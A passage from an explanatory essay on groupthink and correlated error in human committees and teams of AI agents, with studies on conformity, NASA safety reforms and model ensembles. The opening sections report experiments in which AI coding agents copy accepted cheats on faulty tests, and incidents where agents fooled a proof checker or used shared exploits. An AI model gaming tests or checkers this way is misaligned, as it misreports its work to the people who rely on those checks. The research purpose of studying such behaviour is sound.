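The record also shows agents a method that works. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat also cheated. The example seems to matter more than who wrote it. When the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate.

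Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheat. Every agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On the first of two problems, cheating spread from 11 percent of agents to 30 percent in three rounds, but only to 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings. On the second problem, no agent copied the cheat, so whether cheating spreads through a network can evidently depend on the task.

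Behavior also varies by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this result may not hold for every task.

These results resemble normalization of deviance in some ways. Agents broke a written rule, and an accepted violation became a precedent for the next one. Warnings did little once the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 82 percent of agents cheated if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 percent if the record had no label. Similarly, NASA engineers who objected to the O-ring damage were arguing against a series of approved flights.

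However, NASA's standards slipped over several years of repeated analysis, while Vaid's agents cheated after one example. NASA's problem also outlasted the people there, but the agents' cheating mostly did not carry over to new agents. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

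A shared library could make bad practices last longer. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a team of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to fool the automatic checker. The system added every accepted proof to a library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques.

Outside controlled experiments, it is hard to tell how much agents influence one another. In a recent incident, some of OpenAI's agents used exploits that others had suggested on a message board. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

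### Do Janis's conditions apply to agents?

Janis attributed groupthink to people's wish to belong and the stress of a hard choice. Researchers can imitate some of the conditions he described. They can also imitate the fear of exclusion that makes people conform in public.

| In human groups | Nearest equivalent for agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | An instruction to value cohesion | Agents withheld more disagreement (Mansuri and colleagues) |
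| Fear of exclusion | A sentence stating that the vote is public | Four of six models conformed more (Bito and colleagues, described below) |
| Shared background | Copies of one model | All five copies agreed on 79% of questions before discussion (*Not All Flips Are Conformity*) |
| Isolation from outsiders | No access to documents | Teams failed on 75% of questions without documents and 36% with them (Pitre and colleagues) |
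| Recent failures | Six teammates whose honest code failed | Cheating rose from 0% to 14% (Vaid) |
| A forceful leader | A supervising agent | No clear change in how often teams failed (Pitre and colleagues) |

Of Janis's conditions for groupthink, shared background is the closest match, because copies of a model have more in common than any group of people. The other conditions match less closely. A supervising agent does not necessarily push its own opinion the way Janis's leaders did. Teammates' failures may affect an agent by showing that honest code cannot pass the test, rather than by causing anything like stress.

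Fear of exclusion was tested most directly. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had six models vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The researchers gave each model a preference in the prompt and told it that the people it had asked preferred the other fruit. Neither choice was correct, so a model had little factual reason to switch.

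Four of the six models switched more often when told that everyone would see their vote than when told it was secret. Five switched more often when told the vote would count in their performance review. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public vote but reacted strongly to the review.

The models acted like people worried about what others thought, but they had no colleagues and faced no review, and even the preference came from the prompt. A model could learn from human writing that people in such situations tend to go along with others, and then continue the scene the same way. Soffer and colleagues suggest a similar origin for the group bias they found, since a model has no reputation to protect. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, use words such as "colluding" only to describe agents' patterns of behavior, without implying human-like intent.

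These results can reasonably be called conformity, which means only that an agent changed its answer after seeing other answers. Groupthink in Janis's sense also requires members who care about belonging to the group, and none of these experiments shows that agents do. Baron's looser version fits better, because a designer can imitate group identity with a team label, a known norm with a record of accepted work, and uncertainty with a hard question. A designer can therefore often change how a team of agents behaves by editing its prompt or shared record, which is much easier than changing what people want from their colleagues.

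## What reduces shared error?

An organization should know what causes its shared errors before it picks a remedy, because editing a prompt costs almost nothing, while changing how people decide takes time and money. A committee needs someone who will disagree if its members hide their doubts, but it needs another source of information if they all got the same wrong answer from the same model.

### Pressure to agree

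Rose lists Janis's nine recommendations for preventing groupthink. Leaders should invite criticism and keep their own preference to themselves at first. Several groups with different leaders should work on the same question, and each group should sometimes split up to examine a proposal. Members should talk to colleagues they trust outside the group, and the group should invite outside experts to challenge its views. At every meeting, someone should act as devil's advocate and argue against the favoured plan, whatever they think of it. If a rival is involved, the group should take time to consider the rival's warnings and possible intentions. Before announcing a decision, the group should hold a second-chance meeting to reconsider it.

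Most of these steps require only time, though parallel groups need more staff and a group can't consult most outsiders about a secret plan. Rose finds consistent experimental support for impartial leadership but calls for more tests of the preventive steps.

Appointing a devil's advocate has worked less well than Janis hoped. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. The participants all favoured a low sum, but the researchers had scripted every message they received. In some groups, one member seemed to favour a high sum. In others, that member made the same arguments, but everyone knew the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. People who faced the apparently sincere dissenter went on to consider both sides, while those who faced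 the devil's advocate came up with more reasons for the view they already held.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. One kept their own view hidden, one was known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one was known to believe it. Only the sincere dissenter led people to think of more solutions to a management problem, and more creative ones. Even the advocate known to believe the argument did not have this effect, because the experimenter had assigned the role. The "sincere" dissenter was also following a script, so the effect depended on listeners thinking the dissent was sincere.

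These experiments counted thoughts and ideas, which do not always lead to better decisions. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested decisions directly in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. They asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates, and in most groups they gave each member only some of the facts.

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
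|---|---|
| All members preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Members disagreed, but none preferred the best candidate | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and at least one preferred the best candidate | 62% |
| Every member had all the facts | 100% |

Disagreement seems to have helped even when everyone was wrong, mainly because the groups discussed more of the facts. The difference between 7 and 26 percent is barely significant, though, and Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think the earlier experiment did not create disagreement reliably enough to test the idea. However, groups that disagreed spent about 70 percent more time talking.

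A leader can do better by finding out who already disagrees than by assigning someone to pretend. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in which groups with a minority who really disagreed were less likely than groups with a devil's advocate to look only for information that supported their views.

People exposed to a devil's advocate still made better judgments than people who were not, according to a review cited by De Dreu and Weingart (2003). The role may work best alongside real disagreement. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey found that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing course of action when their members disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate.

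No boss can punish an AI for disagreeing, so it might seem an ideal dissenter. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The junior believed that the seniors would decide on a bonus, and received reasons to prefer a bolder option than the seniors did. In half of the groups, an AI posted its own counterarguments to the majority view. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own.

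The AI's own counterarguments raised juniors' satisfaction with the outcome by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the AI relayed juniors' objections instead, they felt less safe speaking up, by 1.4 points, and less satisfied. Several had expected the AI to give their opinion more weight, but the seniors dismissed it, and one senior said they "just kind of ignored it" because it was an AI.

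Only 12 juniors tried each version, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Groups chose what the seniors wanted about 80 percent of the time, so the AI may have made dissenters more comfortable without making them more influential. Like an assigned devil's advocate, the AI gave the group no reason to think that anyone believed what it wrote.

### Gradual acceptance of risk

A sincere dissenter is hard to find once everyone is used to a risk. The usual remedy is to give someone outside the project the power to stop it. This person should not depend on the project for money or promotion, so that they have less reason to see each new problem as acceptable.

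Such a reform can easily weaken, as it did at NASA. After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in 2003 that its head lacked that authority and that safety staff still relied on funding from the programmes they oversaw.

The Board then recommended an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and all waivers of them. In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might come off its tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them, and the shuttle returned safely. Their objections were at least heard, which was an improvement on 1986, when the objections never reached the launch director, but the two officials still could not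 stop the flight.

We can't tell from the shuttle's later record whether the reforms worked. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights and none in the last 22. If the risk per flight had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about 68 percent.

The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, the last of them the Thresher, with 129 people aboard. It then set up SUBSAFE, a programme that checks whether a submarine can keep water out and recover from flooding. The Navy has since lost one submarine, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Better designs probably explain some of the improvement, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered the programme a model, partly because it has clear requirements and grants few waivers.

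Limits written in advance make drift easier to see, but someone who is not responsible for the schedule needs to enforce them. If engineers agree before a test that more than one failure in 10,000 is unacceptable, they cannot quietly decide afterwards that three is normal. Marshall's launch constraint was also a written limit, but the manager of the booster project waived it six times.

Fixed limits also have drawbacks. A limit set before anyone understands a new technology will sometimes block a safe product, and a limit that nobody ever revises makes an institution rigid. A reasonable compromise is to change limits only when there is new evidence, and to apply the changes only to later decisions.

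### Dependence on a common source

The easiest protection against a shared AI error is to write down your own answer before asking the model. The model then can't influence your first answer, and you can compare that answer with your final one to see how much the model changed your mind. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice, including having them decide before they saw it. These people followed bad advice less often than people who were given the advice with an explanation, but they disliked the designs that helped most.

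Asking a second model helps much less than people might expect. Suppose two models each get 100 out of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the second model is right on 90 of the first one's 100 mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.56 for three leading commercial models acting as judges. At that correlation, the second model is right on only about 40 of the 100.

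| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the models disagree | 180 | 79 |
| The first model's mistakes that disagreement reveals | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Chance that they are wrong when they agree | 1.2% | 6.6% |

Someone who relies on one model has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If a second model gives the same answer, that chance falls only to 6.6 percent, because the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.56. A person who checked only the 79 questions on which the models disagreed would still find 40 of the first model's mistakes. To find the rest, the organization needs a source with different weaknesses, such as its own sales records or a customer.

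One model can give more varied suggestions if people prompt it in different ways. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) modified Doshi and Hauser's story experiment by having a model write 300 plots as ten different characters. One was Carlos from the Caribbean, who loved comedy and wrote about a floating hotel drifting into space. Plots by different characters had an average similarity of 83 on a 100-point scale, compared with 91 for plots from the original prompt.

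Wan and Kalman then analysed 97 stories, some by people who could see these plots and some by people who could not, and found no significant homogenization. The study was small, but its estimates are precise enough to make an increase as large as the one Doshi and Hauser found unlikely. But no writers in the new experiment received plots from the original prompt, so a difference between the experiments other than the prompt may explain the result.

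Personas may do less to reduce correlated error. If a model gets a fact wrong, such as whether a country has a sales tax on food, it will probably make the same mistake when it answers as a persona.

**Several assistants.** In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) asked people to write short essays alone, with one AI assistant, or with two that had different roles. For an argumentative essay, for example, one assistant raised counterarguments and the other checked the logic and evidence. Among the 247 writers whose work the researchers kept, the average similarity of ideas was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two.

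One assistant made the ideas significantly more alike than no AI did, but the difference between one assistant and two could be chance (p = 0.065). The two assistants had different roles and came from different companies, so we cannot tell the effect of a second model from that of a second role. Essays improved about equally with one assistant or two, but more people felt overwhelmed or confused with two.

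An ensemble of AI models can do as well as separate judges only if its members' errors are not too similar, so an organization should choose members by comparing their past errors, not their brand names. It should also keep the individual answers, because an average of 50 percent could mean that every member answered 50 percent, or that half answered 100 percent and half answered 0.

**Randomization.** When many employers use the same score, randomness can keep them from all rejecting the same people. Jain and colleagues argue that what matters is whether different people get opportunities, so a single algorithm could be acceptable if it included some randomness. For example, if ten employers share a score and a cutoff, an applicant who falls just below the cutoff is rejected by all ten. If each employer instead independently interviews a random one in five borderline applicants, that applicant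 has an 89 percent chance of at least one interview.

Giving some interviews at random to applicants just below the cutoff means turning away others who scored slightly higher. This does little harm only if the score can't reliably separate applicants near the cutoff. Randomization also spreads errors across different people without necessarily reducing the number of errors. It makes no sense for a question such as whether a patient has cancer.

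**Training for independent mistakes.** Cohen and colleagues ask whether a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. The answer depends on why a model fails. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order in which the model sees examples. If a model fails someone only because of those choices, retraining will often fix the mistake, but it cannot fill a gap in the data.

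They prove a guarantee for the first situation. Let *q* be the chance that one training run gets a person wrong. Let *ρ* be the chance that the same random choices give that person different answers when the dataset changes. If *q* is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √*ρ* of possible datasets, the chance that *k* runs all get the person wrong is at most

(2*q* + √*ρ*)ᵏ

With *q* at 0.05, *ρ* at 0.0001 and three runs, this is 0.11³, or about 0.13 percent, for at least 99 percent of datasets. One shared model would fail the person 5 percent of the time. But making *ρ* that small takes an enormous amount of data. Training each model on its own fresh sample usually requires less. It triples the data needed and reduces the chance that all three fail to 0.05³, or about 0.01 percent.

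These results are theorems about yes-or-no predictions, not tests of commercial AI. Cohen and colleagues leave the case where companies adapt models that share a foundation model for future work. In that case, fresh data at the last stage might not remove a gap that every version inherited from the foundation model.

### A product launch, step by step

Suppose a five-person committee has to decide whether to launch an electric pressure cooker. It could combine several of these remedies in this order.

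1. **Set the limits.** Before seeing any results, the committee writes down that it will not launch if more than one lid in 10,000 fails in testing or if it expects first-year sales below 20,000. Only the safety director, who reports to the board, can waive the lid limit.
2. **Forecast alone.** Each member privately writes down a sales forecast and the best reason not to launch. The forecasts are 12,000, 15,000, 18,000, 26,000 and 34,000, an average of 21,000.
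3. **Consult AI.** Members use different models where possible and ask different questions, such as why similar products failed or what would put customers off. They write their new forecasts beside the old ones. These run from 22,000 to 26,000, with an average of 24,000.
4. **Compare the two sets.** Someone outside the committee collects the forecasts and shows them without names. Three members started below the limit, but all five are now above it. If the models gave them similar figures, the new agreement is not five separate confirmations.
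5. **Discuss what only one person knows.** The chair speaks last and first asks for facts that the others may not have. The member who forecast 12,000 has heard that a large retailer plans to stop selling kitchen appliances. The committee calls the retailer, which confirms it.
6. **Forecast again, privately.** The average is now 18,000, so the committee postpones the launch.

Someone will probably argue that 18,000 is close enough to 20,000. Because the committee set its limit before it had a forecast, it would have to change the limit openly. It should also save each forecast and compare it with actual sales after the launch. After a few dozen products, it will know whether its members and models tend to make the same mistakes, and how much weight each deserves.

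The procedure might take an extra day or two. That is worthwhile for a product that costs millions to launch, but not for choosing the colour of its box.

### When diversity costs too much accuracy

A different model is not worth adding if it is much less accurate. Suppose someone averages the estimates of two unbiased models, and the first has an error variance of 1. The table shows how much the second helps if it is equally accurate, and how inaccurate it can be before the average is worse than the first model alone.

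| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average, if equally accurate | Averaging does harm if the second model's variance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.2 |

An independent source can be almost three times as bad as the first model by this measure and still improve the average. A source whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first model's has to be nearly as good as that model to improve it. Giving the weaker source less weight reduces the harm, but choosing the right weight requires a record of past errors.

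Diversity can also increase errors if each case goes through only one tool. Suppose a hospital group can train one diagnostic tool on all its data or two tools on half the data each. The single tool would miss 5 percent of cancers, and each of the two would miss 8 percent. If the two tools' errors are independent, a cancer patient whose scan goes through both has only a 0.64 percent chance that both miss the cancer. But a patient whose scan goes through just one of them has an 8 percent chance of a miss instead of 5. To reduce missed cancers overall, the group should train two tools only if more than about 41 percent of cancer patients will get both.
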